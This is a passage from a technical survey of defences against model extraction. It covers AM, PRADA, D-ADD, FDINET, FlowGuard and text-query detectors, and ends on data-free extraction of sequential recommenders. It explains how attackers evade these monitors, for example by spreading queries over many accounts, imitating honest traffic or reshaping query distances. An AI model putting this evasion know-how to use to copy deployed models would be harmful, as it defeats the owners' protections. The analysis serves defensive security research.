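The loss is 2.30 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 when that probability is 0.1. It does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

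A steep switch then combines the two outputs:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}}, \qquad \nu = 1000$$

The table shows two queries to a classifier for beagles, poodles and huskies, with $\tau = 0.7$. The network outputs are invented for the example.

| | Photograph of a beagle | Photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Target's output | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) |
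| Second network's output | (0.02, 0.68, 0.30) | (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) |
| $y_{\max}-\tau$ | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| $\alpha$ | about $10^{-109}$ | almost exactly 1 |
| Returned answer | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) |

The two outputs mix noticeably only when $y_{\max}$ is within about 0.005 of the threshold. At 0.701, $\alpha$ is 0.27, and at 0.705 it is below 0.01.

AM computes $y_{\max}$ internally, so it also works when customers see only labels. In the example, a label-only service using AM would return "beagle" for the first query and "husky" for the second, while the undefended target would return "beagle" for both.

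A higher threshold $\tau$ means that more attack queries get false answers, but so do more legitimate ones. The paper's text states the reverse, but its formulas support this reading. The owner sets $\tau$ as high as the acceptable loss of accuracy allows. The second network less than doubles the computation per query, which is far less than MAD adds, but the owner has to retrain the target model.

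### Results on four datasets

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested AM on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17, which contains images of 17 flower species. The Knockoff Nets attacker sent 50,000 queries from another dataset. It used handwritten letters and digits against MNIST and FashionMNIST, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and ImageNet against Flowers-17. The Jacobian attacker started with 150 genuine images and ran six rounds of augmentation, for up to 9,600 images. Each surrogate had the same architecture as its target, and the surrogates for CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17 started from ImageNet weights.

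AM and MAD differed most on Flowers-17. When the defended targets were about 91% accurate, the Knockoff Nets surrogate reached 14.3% under AM and 63.6% under MAD. Guessing would give 6%. But the undefended target was 98.2% accurate, so AM lowered the target's accuracy by seven percentage points. The paper reports that AM still reduced surrogate accuracy by up to 40% when the loss in target accuracy was less than half a point.

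AM's advantage over MAD was smaller against the Jacobian attack. When that attacker trained on top labels, AM did about as well as MAD or slightly better. Switching to top labels made the Knockoff Nets attacker's surrogate worse under both defences.

Kariyappa and Qureshi explain the gap between AM and MAD partly by correlation, because part of the honest answer survives in MAD's mixture. They measured this with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no class in common:

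$$H(y,y') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\sqrt{y_k}-\sqrt{y'_k}\big)^2}$$

In the earlier worked example, MAD changed (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.589, 0.111, 0.300), a Hellinger distance of 0.25. AM's separate network might return (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), a distance of 0.67. On MNIST, with both defended targets at 92% accuracy, AM's answers to the attacker were further from the honest ones than MAD's. Even clearer evidence that MAD's answers remain useful to an attacker is that when Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the perturbation until the target's own accuracy fell to 0%, surrogates on MNIST and Flowers-17 still reached about 50%.

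Unlike MAD, AM also changes mainly the attacker's answers, so it can change them far more for the same loss of accuracy. The experiments don't separate this advantage from the effect of correlation. Testing a version of MAD that poisoned only the answers to low-confidence queries would have separated the two.

### Attackers who know about AM

An attacker could copy the model and its defence together. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept that this would work with unlimited queries. But they argue that few of the attacker's queries get the model's real predictions, so a good copy would need many more queries. They add that the owner could block a customer who sends mostly out-of-distribution inputs.

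The attacker might also try to tell honest answers from false ones. The formula makes this partly possible, because well away from the threshold every honest answer has a top probability above $\tau$. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can discard any answer whose top probability is below it. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest flattening the target's probabilities or sharpening the second network's until the two networks' confidence looks the same, but they did not test this. Flattening would make the probabilities less useful to honest customers, so sharpening the false answers seems the better choice.

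### Do attackers lack suitable data?

AM depends on the attacker having few in-distribution inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that someone with a large labelled dataset from the target's domain could train their own model. *D-ADD* likewise says that an attacker with enough such data does not need extraction.

This argument is weak because it depends on the attacker's data being labelled. Photographs of birds are easy to find, but naming the species takes an expert, and the attacker may be querying the target to get those labels. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* makes this objection to every defence that looks for out-of-distribution queries. Public datasets, search engines and data vendors can supply unlabelled inputs for almost any domain. If these inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, a detector can do no better than guess. The claim about availability may be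 too strong for some medical or industrial data, but it is fair for birds, dogs and traffic signs.

Cheng and colleagues add that many large models now learn from broad public data, which attackers can also collect. Their own defence, MISLEADER, therefore treats all queries alike. An owner who can't tell customers from attackers has to keep every answer useful, which limits the protection. Against a label-only, data-free attack with 8 million queries, MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 surrogate only from 84.7% to 71.0%.

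*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) still assumes that attack queries are likely to be out-of-distribution. It protects models of networks such as social graphs, and calibrates its defence on a separate set of out-of-distribution inputs.

### Honest users with unusual inputs

The owner chooses the threshold $\tau$ by measuring accuracy on test data similar to the training data, so the measurement leaves out legitimate but unusual queries, such as a customer's blurred photo of a dog. Without AM, that customer might receive the probabilities (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) and see that the classifier is unsure. With AM, they receive a deliberately wrong answer that may look confident. In medical diagnosis, such an answer could be worse than a refusal.

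*D-ADD* measures how much unusual honest queries weaken the softmax test. The target was an MNIST digit classifier, the attacker sent pictures of clothes, and the threshold was set to let 95% of honest queries through. The share of attack queries that also got through was 5% when honest customers sent MNIST digits, but 57% when they sent digits from USPS, a noisier, lower-resolution collection. The target was less confident about the unfamiliar digits, so the threshold had to drop to keep accepting 95% of them.

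### Confident answers to strange inputs

A classifier can also be confident about inputs that have nothing to do with its task. In the same experiments, a clothing classifier was so confident about handwritten digits that 91% of them passed as honest queries. AM addresses this with outlier exposure, but the only outliers the target is trained on are those the owner chose.

Atli and colleagues instead put a separate detector in front of the target. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a simple classifier that separates the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet images. The table compares this detector with the softmax test on a Knockoff Nets attack that uses 10,000 other ImageNet images. All figures are percentages.

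| Target's task | Honest queries passed, separate detector | Attack queries caught, separate detector | Attack queries caught, softmax test passing 95% of honest queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 56 | 63 | 13 |
| CUB200 | 93 | 93 | 39 |
| Eye disease (retina images) | 99 | 99 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 99 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 96 | 33 |

The softmax test caught only 5% of the photographs sent to the retina classifier, even though they look very different from retinal images. The separate detector caught 99%, and its results barely changed when the attacker used another public collection, OpenImages. It failed on Caltech256, where 42% of the class names also occur in ImageNet. This defence is therefore much easier to apply to narrow tasks than to general ones. Because the detector checks each query separately, an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts.

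### Judging several queries together

A single query often provides too little evidence to tell an attacker from a legitimate user, since either may send unusual or ordinary queries. Later detectors therefore base each decision on several queries.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, compare each query with typical training images inside the target. For every class they choose $K$ "anchor" images that the target classifies with high confidence. If the target assigns a query $x$ to class $c$, the detector measures how far its internal features lie from those of each anchor $x_{c,j}$ at several layers $l$:

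$$\mathcal I^{\,l}_j = \big\lVert F^{\,l}(x)-F^{\,l}(x_{c,j})\big\rVert_2$$

For CIFAR-10, 100 anchors and five layers give 500 distances. A small network, trained on the target's data and an auxiliary dataset, takes these distances and outputs "yes" or "no". The detector raises an alarm when the share of "yes" outputs in a batch of queries is too high.

With batches of 50, it caught 80% of Knockoff Nets batches against the CIFAR-10 classifier and 100% against the traffic-sign classifier, with false alarm rates of 4% and 0% respectively. It also caught every batch from the data-free attack DFME on both targets. The Knockoff Nets tests favoured the defender because the auxiliary images and the attacker's queries came from different parts of the same collection.

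An attacker who knows the method can alter each query until its features, as computed by a public network, resemble those of a genuine training image. This cut detection of Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 51% with one public network and to 32% with another. Yao and colleagues call the decrease slight, which is hard to accept. Mixing in queries on genuine inputs also worked, but the attacker needs a supply of such inputs, and the total number of queries rose to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original 50,000.

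Testing whether two accounts' distances have the same average can reveal attackers who split the work among several accounts. The test identified colluding pairs with over 91% accuracy among 100 accounts, but by then each account had sent 50,000 queries, enough for a whole Knockoff Nets attack.

**D-ADD** keeps a short window of each account's latest queries, 16 or 32 in the main tests. It groups them by the class that the target predicts and compares each group with the training images of that class. With $n_c$ of the $N$ queries in class $c$, the score is

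$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\left(\lVert\mu_c-\hat\mu_c\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_c+\hat\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_c\hat\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\big]\right)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of the training images' features, and the symbols with hats are the same statistics for the window. With a single feature, the expression in brackets is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose that in the training set the feature has a mean of 5 for beagles and 8 for huskies, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An attacker's window contains 12 images classified as beagles, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and four classified as huskies, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. The class distances are 5 and 1, so the score is $0.75\times5+0.25\times1=4$. An honest user's window would score close to 0. If the score exceeds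 a threshold, the account receives random answers.

Since D-ADD compares each class only with itself, a customer who sends only images of beagles does not look suspicious. To allow for blurred or noisy images, it also pulls each query's features towards the class centres, in proportion to the predicted probabilities. A query that clearly belongs to one class moves towards that class's centre, while a strange one is pulled in all directions and hardly moves.

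When honest customers sent USPS digits, 2% of attack queries got through, compared with 57% under the softmax test. The clothing classifier no longer let any digits through. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that *D-ADD* reports for Knockoff Nets surrogates.

| Dataset | No defence | AM | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 | 83.5 | 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 48.7 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 77.2 | 12.4 |
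| CIFAR-100 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 3.2 |
| Flowers-17 | 82.4 | 27.2 | 6.9 |

Under D-ADD, the surrogates did little better than guessing, and the targets lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. D-ADD needs no retraining or examples of attacks, and it adds less than 5 milliseconds per query. AM appears to help the attacker on CIFAR-100, but this is probably because the two figures come from different set-ups.

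These conditions favour the defence, because each attacker sends one foreign dataset through one account. The paper also tested an attacker who mixed 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images into the foreign ones. The surrogate reached only 27.5%, far worse than one trained on the genuine images alone, because the foreign images led D-ADD to treat the whole window as suspicious. Such an attacker would do better to send only the genuine images, which D-ADD is unlikely to flag. New accounts are another gap, because each window starts full of training images and the first few queries are therefore likely to get unaltered answers.

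### Detecting queries to text classifiers

Attackers can copy some text classifiers by sending them nonsense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna and colleagues sent random sequences of words to a film-review classifier and trained a surrogate on its answers. The surrogate was 90.1% accurate, compared with 93.1% for the target. No honest customer would send such queries, so they should be easy to detect.

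Krishna and colleagues trained a detector to protect a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The detector used the classifier's scores and internal features to tell genuine sentence pairs from fake ones built from Wikipedia text. It was 99.3% accurate on more fakes of this kind, 99.1% on random words and 87.4% on genuine pairs with the words shuffled. The service would then return a random answer to each query flagged as fake, much as AM does.

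They recommend this only for tasks where genuine queries are hard to collect. Sentence pairs with a logical relation are fairly rare, for example, while ordinary opinions are common. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses a ready-made language model to pick relevant sentences from a public corpus, then keeps a varied sample. Its surrogates matched the target more closely than those from earlier attacks, with fewer queries.

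Single-query detection works badly against natural sentences like these. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested two established detectors on attack queries from several sources. One detector ranked a random attack query as stranger than a random honest one 49.5% of the time, and the other did so 70.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

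Their alternative converts each query into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning and compares a window of 1,500 queries, $T$, with past honest traffic, $R$. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, based on a similarity function $k$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(T,T)} + \overline{k(R,R)} - 2\,\overline{k(T,R)}$$

Each bar stands for an average over pairs of queries. The result is near zero when queries in the window resemble honest ones as much as they resemble each other. The owner sets the alarm level by comparing honest queries with other honest queries, so the owner doesn't need examples of attacks.

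Across 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, including film reviews and news topics, this method caught every window that consisted only of attack queries and falsely flagged 0.3% of honest windows. It caught 93.7% of windows when attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, and 59.0% when they made up a twentieth. Small windows were nearly useless against diluted attacks. In a test on five of the combinations, the method caught only 1.2% of 100-query windows when a twentieth of the queries were attacks.

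Liu and colleagues also let the MeaeQ attacker choose queries that looked more like honest film-review traffic. Detection at the one-twentieth share fell from 84% to 70%, but so did the surrogate's accuracy, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The record of honest traffic is a more serious weakness. When attack queries made up 5% of that record, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes three query detectors for language models in its benchmark, and all three also judge queries in batches or streams. If a flagged batch comes from one account, the owner knows whom to block or mislead. But an alarm about traffic from many customers does not identify which queries should get the false answers.

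## PRADA: detecting extraction from the distances between queries

PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, examines the series of queries that one client sends and raises an alarm for a possible attack when the distances between them look artificial. It does not try to decide whether any single query is malicious. It never compares a query with the target's training data, although papers often group it with out-of-distribution tests.

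PRADA's tests included simulated honest clients that sent images of random noise to a digit classifier. An out-of-distribution test should flag every such image, but PRADA should ignore them because the distances between random images are not unusual. If a client instead sends a genuine handwritten 7 and then dozens of slightly altered copies, an out-of-distribution test may accept each copy as an ordinary digit, but PRADA should detect the attack from the unusual distances between the copies.

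### The algorithm

PRADA keeps two records for each client. One is a list $D$ of distances, and the other is a reference set $G_c$ of earlier queries for each class $c$. When a query $x$ arrives:

1. The target assigns $x$ to a class $c$.
2. PRADA measures the distance from $x$ to every query in $G_c$ and adds the smallest one, $d_{\min}$, to $D$. For images it uses the Euclidean distance between pixel values.
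3. If $d_{\min}$ is above a threshold $T_c$, the query joins $G_c$. The threshold is the mean of the smallest distances recorded for the members of $G_c$, minus their standard deviation, and it never falls. Near-repeats of a stored query therefore stay out of the set.
4. Once $D$ holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the values that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$ on the rest. If $W$ is below a limit $\delta$, PRADA raises the alarm.

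The first query in each class only starts that class's reference set and adds nothing to $D$. PRADA repeats step 4 after every further query, and cancels the alarm if $W$ rises back above the threshold.

The table follows a client whose first five images all get the label "7". The distances are invented.

| Query | Distances to stored queries | Added to $D$ | Threshold | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
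| 1 | – | – | – | Yes |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 10.0, 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 9.6, 8.5, 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 9.7, 8.4, 2.9, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | No |

The Shapiro-Wilk statistic measures how closely a set of $n$ values fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

$$W = \frac{(a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n)^2}{(d_1-\bar{d})^2 + (d_2-\bar{d})^2 + \dots + (d_n-\bar{d})^2}$$

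Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the values sorted from smallest to largest, and $\bar{d}$ is their mean. The constants $a_i$ depend on the expected values of a sorted normal sample of that size. $W$ is at most 1, and a low value means a poor fit to a normal distribution. For three values, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. The distances 7, 8 and 9 give a $W$ of 1, while 2.8, 2.8 and 9 give 0.75, the lowest possible score for three values. Juuti and colleagues tried two other normality tests, but chose this one because it separated honest clients from attackers most clearly.

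### Why honest distances should look normal

The argument starts from the geometric result that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is almost normally distributed. Images are points in such a space because pixel values have a fixed range. The squared distance between two images is the sum of one contribution per pixel, and a sum of many small contributions tends towards a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues also expect an honest client's queries to come from one consistent source.

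An attacker who mixes artificial queries with genuine ones controls the distances between them. Jacobian-based augmentation moves every pixel of a digit image by the same step. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a step of 0.1 puts the new image $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ away from the old one, whatever the digit. The attacker's distances cluster at such values, so their histogram has spikes instead of a bell curve.

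The geometrical result does not quite cover what PRADA measures, because photographs are not random points in a cube. PRADA also records the distance to the nearest earlier query in the class, and the smallest of many normally distributed values is not normally distributed. The claim that distances between honest users' queries are nearly normal therefore depends on experiments, and it held better for digits than for traffic signs.

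### Alarms on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested four attacks on classifiers for MNIST digits and German traffic signs. One was Jacobian-based augmentation, and another was their own "random-target" variant, which moves each image towards a randomly chosen class. The "colour-shift" attack changes the colours of whole images. The "line-search" attack, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, starts with random images and searches for points near the class boundaries.

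To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients who each sent 6,000 queries. Some sent digits or signs from other collections, and some sent noise. They divided each client's queries into stretches of 50 and counted the stretches with at least one alarm. The other columns give the number of queries the attacker had sent when the alarm came.

| Target | $\delta$ | False alarms | Jacobian-based augmentation | Random-target | Colour-shift | Line-search |
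|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | 120 | 140 | – | 5,560 |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | – | 5,560 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%* | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

\* Without the photo sequences described below.

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to artificial queries. The attacks began with ten genuine images per class, or 100 for digits and 430 for signs. The line-search attack switched only after 5,000 random images, so its alarm came late, but this hardly matters because even with about 100,000 queries its surrogate agreed with the digit classifier on only 6.3% of test images.

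By the time PRADA raises the alarm, however, the attacker already has the classifier's answers for the genuine images. With well-tuned training, a surrogate built from only 100 digits reached 82.9% agreement with the classifier, compared with 97.9% after 102,400 queries. The alarm does more to prevent adversarial examples. Among those designed to produce a particular wrong class, 6.5% fooled the digit classifier when the surrogate was trained only on genuine images, compared with 39.3% after the full attack. For traffic signs, the share rose from 16.9% to 84.8%.

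The 84.8% came from the random-target attack, which PRADA missed on traffic signs at the two lower settings of $\delta$. That attack takes large steps, and the distances between its queries happened to resemble those between natural photographs of signs. At the only setting that raised no false alarms on traffic signs, PRADA therefore missed the attack that produced the best adversarial examples.

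Raising $\delta$ to 0.94 catches it, but also flags some honest clients. Juuti and colleagues imitated a self-driving car with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each sequence taken while approaching one sign. Photographs are close together within a sequence and far apart across sequences, so the distances are far from normally distributed. These sequences set off many false alarms at $\delta = 0.94$. The 0.1% figure in the table excludes them. Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA "perhaps cannot be reliably deployed in all scenarios".

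Even the small false alarm rates produce many alarms over a long series of queries. A client who sends 6,000 queries passes through 120 stretches, so at a rate of 0.6%, an honest client triggers an alarm in 0.7 of them on average. An owner who blocks accounts at the first alarm could lose many honest customers, although a few customers may trigger most of the alarms. Juuti and colleagues suggest either blocking accounts or returning the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker believes an image has crossed a class boundary when it has not.

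### Memory and time

PRADA has to store the images in every client's reference sets. A digit image takes 561 bytes on average and a traffic sign 9.3 kilobytes. For an honest client who had sent 6,000 queries, the reference sets took up 1.0 to 1.9 megabytes for digits and 28 to 30 megabytes for signs, because they held about a third to a half of the images. A service with a few hundred simultaneous clients would need a few gigabytes, which Juuti and colleagues consider reasonable for a cloud server. These images are small by current standards, and larger ones would take more space. *D-ADD* instead keeps a short window of features, which takes 64 kilobytes for 64 queries, regardless of how many the client has sent.

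PRADA also has to compare each new query with everything stored for its class. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, needed about 33 hours to run PRADA on 300,000 digit images, or 0.4 seconds per image. They expect the delay to increase as more images arrive, so they consider PRADA impractical for a commercial service.

### Attackers who do not space their queries

PRADA depends on attack queries being artificially spaced, and photographs from a public collection are not. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, which shares four authors with the PRADA paper, acknowledges that PRADA was not designed for Knockoff Nets and does not generalise to that attack.

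Yao and colleagues tested PRADA on batches of 500 queries from six attacks, two of each type. They had set $\delta$ to give few false alarms on separate honest data. The table shows the percentage of batches that PRADA flagged.

| Target's task | Altered images | Natural images | Generated images | Honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100, 100 | 28, 39 | 30, 19 | 36 |
| Traffic signs | 97, 97 | 0, 1 | 1, 16 | 9 |
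| Faces | 100, 100 | 3, 1 | 5, 9 | 6 |
| Skin cancer | 98, 98 | 28, 26 | 23, 34 | 1 |

PRADA caught nearly every batch of altered images, but it was little use against the other attacks. On CIFAR-10 it flagged honest batches more often than Knockoff Nets batches, which are the first figure under "Natural images". (With batches of 50 it caught nothing, as one would expect of a method that waits for 100 distances.)

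The tests in *D-ADD* help explain the failure. When an attacker takes all queries from one natural collection, the distances between them form much the same bell shape as an honest client's. Mixing in genuine images, up to 30% of the total, hardly changed the shape. PRADA gave attack queries only slightly lower $W$ scores than honest ones.

*D-ADD* also reports how often PRADA ranks attack queries as more suspicious than honest ones, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 42% on CIFAR-10, 50% on clothing, 63% on digits, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 98% on flowers. The score also depended on which classes honest clients sent. With digits from another collection, it was 35% if clients sent all ten digits but 97% if they sent only three, possibly because PRADA pools distances from all classes, and distances from fewer classes may be closer to a normal distribution. A model owner therefore cannot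 assume that good results with one group of customers will hold for another.

The evidence on generated images is less consistent. None of the 300,000 images that Yuan and colleagues generated to copy a digit classifier set off PRADA. A likely reason is that the images started as Gaussian noise and kept some of its near-normal spacing. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the result to the noise making the distances between images too small to detect. Small distances alone cannot be the reason, because $W$ stays the same when every distance shrinks by the same factor.

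*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. When all queries came from one account, PRADA caught 84% of those from the data-free attack MAZE and 83% from DisGUIDE, a similar attack, with no false alarms. The test was run once, on one CIFAR-10 classifier, with only 200 attack queries and 200 honest ones. The original algorithm does not test a client's first 100 queries, so it could not have flagged 84% of 200 queries as they arrived. Schwarzer and colleagues must have shortened the waiting period or counted detections differently. Generators differ in how they produce images, so PRADA may well detect some of them, but an owner could not rely on it.

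### The cost of avoiding detection

An attacker who does use artificial queries can try to make the distances between them look normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the algorithm and the value of $\delta$, and estimated that for every useful query the attacker would need 3 to 10 extra ones that contribute nothing to the surrogate. This is a lower bound, because they adjusted only the list of distances and did not create queries to match. Their simpler attempts to create such queries failed.

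The cost of the additional queries is a weak deterrent. The attacks in the estimate needed between 4,764 and 99,990 more queries, which would cost between 5 and 1,000 dollars at the 2018 prices of 1 to 10 dollars per 1,000 queries. The additional queries matter more where each client has a strict quota.

An attacker can also avoid detection by changing the spacing of the useful queries. Juuti and colleagues warn that this may make the surrogate worse, but their traffic-sign result shows that it does not have to, since the attack that PRADA missed at the lower settings also produced the best adversarial examples.

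### Accounts acting together

PRADA analyses each client's queries separately, and Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts can evade it. In tests by Schwarzer and colleagues, splitting the queries among 100 accounts reduced detection from 84% and 83% to zero.

That result was inevitable, because 200 queries divided among 100 accounts is only two each. PRADA's algorithm never applies the normality test to an account that sends 100 queries or fewer, so an attacker could send 50,000 queries from 500 accounts without any of them being tested. Whether this is realistic depends on how hard accounts are to get. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* suggests that a vendor could make many accounts unaffordable by charging each customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, but this would also exclude honest customers who need only a few predictions. Identity checks and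 rate limits inconvenience customers too, and according to the paper they would only slow the attacker down.

Another test, by Yao and colleagues, looks for accounts that behave alike. Its reported accuracy of over 91% is hard to interpret. Among 100 accounts there are 4,950 pairs, and if 20 accounts work together, only 190 of those pairs are partners. If the figure covers all pairs, a detector that never reported partners would score 96%. If it covers only the true partners, as the notation in the formula may imply, it does not count honest accounts that the test wrongly links.

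The test also did not reliably distinguish Knockoff Nets from ActiveThief, another attack that used the same image collection. It therefore seems to detect where the images came from more than who sent them, so two unrelated attackers using the same public dataset would look like one attacker.

An owner can avoid the problem by checking each query on its own. *FlowGuard*, proposed by Schwarzer and colleagues, trains a network called a normalising flow to estimate how probable an input is under the distribution of legitimate data, and blocks inputs whose probability is too low. It caught 96.5% of MAZE queries and all DisGUIDE queries, whether they came from one account or 100. It also blocked 17% of honest queries, which few services could accept. *FlowGuard* is an out-of-distribution test, so it does not use the distances between queries that distinguish PRADA, and it shares the usual weakness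 against attackers whose data resembles legitimate data. Schwarzer and colleagues add that an attacker who generates images with the detector in mind could bring their probability closer to that of honest queries. They designed the method for intrusion detection in energy networks but have so far tested it only on CIFAR-10 images.

PRADA is better suited to a model that runs on a customer's own device behind hardware protection. Such a model has only one client, so an attacker has no other accounts to spread the queries over. PRADA needs little memory in this setting, and blocking the client ends the attack on that device.

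### Other detectors that keep a history

Some detectors use a client's history to measure something other than the shape of the distances, such as how much the client has learned. The Extraction Monitor, which Manish Kesarwani and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates this by training a stand-in model on each client's queries and the target's answers. It warns the owner when the stand-in agrees with the target too often.

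The monitor measures the danger more directly than PRADA does, but its stand-in also learns a great deal from honest queries. When Yao and colleagues tested the monitor, it gave high scores to honest clients and low scores to two data-free attacks, DFME and DaST. At least one of those low scores was misleading, since the surrogate that DFME trained to copy the traffic-sign classifier put the right answer among its top three 93% of the time. The monitor also needs a separate network for every client.

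SEAT, from 2021, learns to recognise altered versions of the same image and looks for accounts that send many similar pairs. In Yao and colleagues' tests with batches of 500, it caught 69 to 91% of altered-image batches, fewer than PRADA did. But it caught 75 to 90% of generated-image batches, while PRADA caught at most 34%. It caught 45 to 65% of natural-image batches on three of the four tasks and none on the fourth, faces. It flagged at most 4% of honest batches.

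Zhao and colleagues describe two more methods in their survey. One uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its inputs, to track how the distribution of a user's queries changes over time. The other, HODA, is based on how hard the queries are for the target to classify. They warn that detectors such as PRADA and SEAT may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary customers. *DiMEx* (2026) proposes a "Hybrid Stateful Ensemble", which, like the autoencoder method, tracks how a client's queries change instead of comparing them with a fixed distribution.

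### Choosing a distance

PRADA can in principle protect any classifier, but the owner has to supply a meaningful measure of distance between inputs. Juuti and colleagues suggest decibels for sound and the sum of absolute differences for malware features. The owner also has to choose $\delta$ for each service by collecting honest queries for a while and taking the highest value that causes no false alarms. If an attacker is already active during that period, the owner may set $\delta$ too low to catch the attack later.

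Pixel distance is a crude measure even for images, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change the distance a lot without changing what the picture shows. SEAT and the detector by Yao and colleagues therefore compare features that a network has computed. Text needs a learned representation even more, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A recommender's input is often a list of items that a user has clicked on, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two such lists.

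## How recommender systems are extracted from ranked lists

Research on copying recommender systems has concentrated on *sequential recommenders*, which predict a user's next choice from the ordered history of their past choices. Given a history $x = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$, the recommender scores every item in its catalogue, much as a classifier scores its classes. It then returns only a *top-k list*, which contains the $k$ highest-scoring items in order, without scores or probabilities. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes such lists as the typical output of deployed systems.

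A ranked list can contain far more information than a classifier's top label. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, while an ordered list of 100 films from a catalogue of 3,416 carries at most about 1,170 bits. The real amount is smaller because similar films tend to appear together.

### Measuring a recommender and its copy

To test a recommender, researchers hide the last item in each user's history and see where the recommender ranks it. *Hit ratio@k* is the share of users whose hidden item is among the top $k$. *NDCG@k* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes the position into account. A hidden item at rank $r$ earns $1/\log_2(r+1)$, or nothing if it is outside the top $k$, and the scores are averaged over all users. *Agreement@k* compares the target's top $k$ items, $B_k$, with the surrogate's, $W_k$:

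$$\text{Agreement@}k = \frac{|B_k \cap W_k|}{k}$$

Suppose the target returns items 3, 1, 5, the surrogate returns 1, 5, 8, and the user's hidden item is 1. Both lists contain the hidden item, so both models score a hit. The surrogate ranks it first and has an NDCG@3 of 1, while the target ranks it second and has an NDCG@3 of 0.63. The surrogate therefore does better for this user, although it is not an exact copy of the target. The lists share two of three items, so agreement@3 is 0.67. Agreement ignores order, so a surrogate that returned 5, 1, 3 would have an agreement@3 of 1.

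Several attack papers rank the hidden item against only 100 randomly chosen items, which makes hit ratios look high because random guessing would already give a hit ratio@10 of about 10%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* that this sampling can bias the results, and they rank the whole catalogue instead.

### Building artificial histories

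An attacker who wants to query a recommender needs plausible histories. Image attackers can use public photographs, but a history from one shop is of little use at another that sells different products. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, solved this by letting the target supply the histories itself:

1. Start a history with a random item.
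2. Send the history to the target and save the list it returns.
3. Pick an item from that list at random and add it to the history.
4. Repeat until the history reaches a set length.

The attacker needs no real user data and does not have to know which items are popular. Yue and colleagues tested the attack on the datasets MovieLens-1M (film ratings), Steam (computer games) and Amazon Beauty (cosmetics). The targets returned lists of 100 items, and the attacker built 5,000 histories for each target.

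The reported query counts treat each history as one query, which understates how many queries the attack needs. The attacker gets a new list after every choice, and the film histories were 200 items long, so 5,000 histories yield about a million lists. All 6,040 real users in the dataset made roughly that many choices. The reported counts are therefore not comparable with the 5,000 or 50,000 queries of an attack on an image classifier.

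### Learning from order alone

The attacker trains the surrogate to put items in the same order as the target. Let $s_i$ be the surrogate's score for the item that the target ranked $i$-th, and $s_i^{\text{neg}}$ its score for a randomly chosen item that is not on the list. The loss has two parts:

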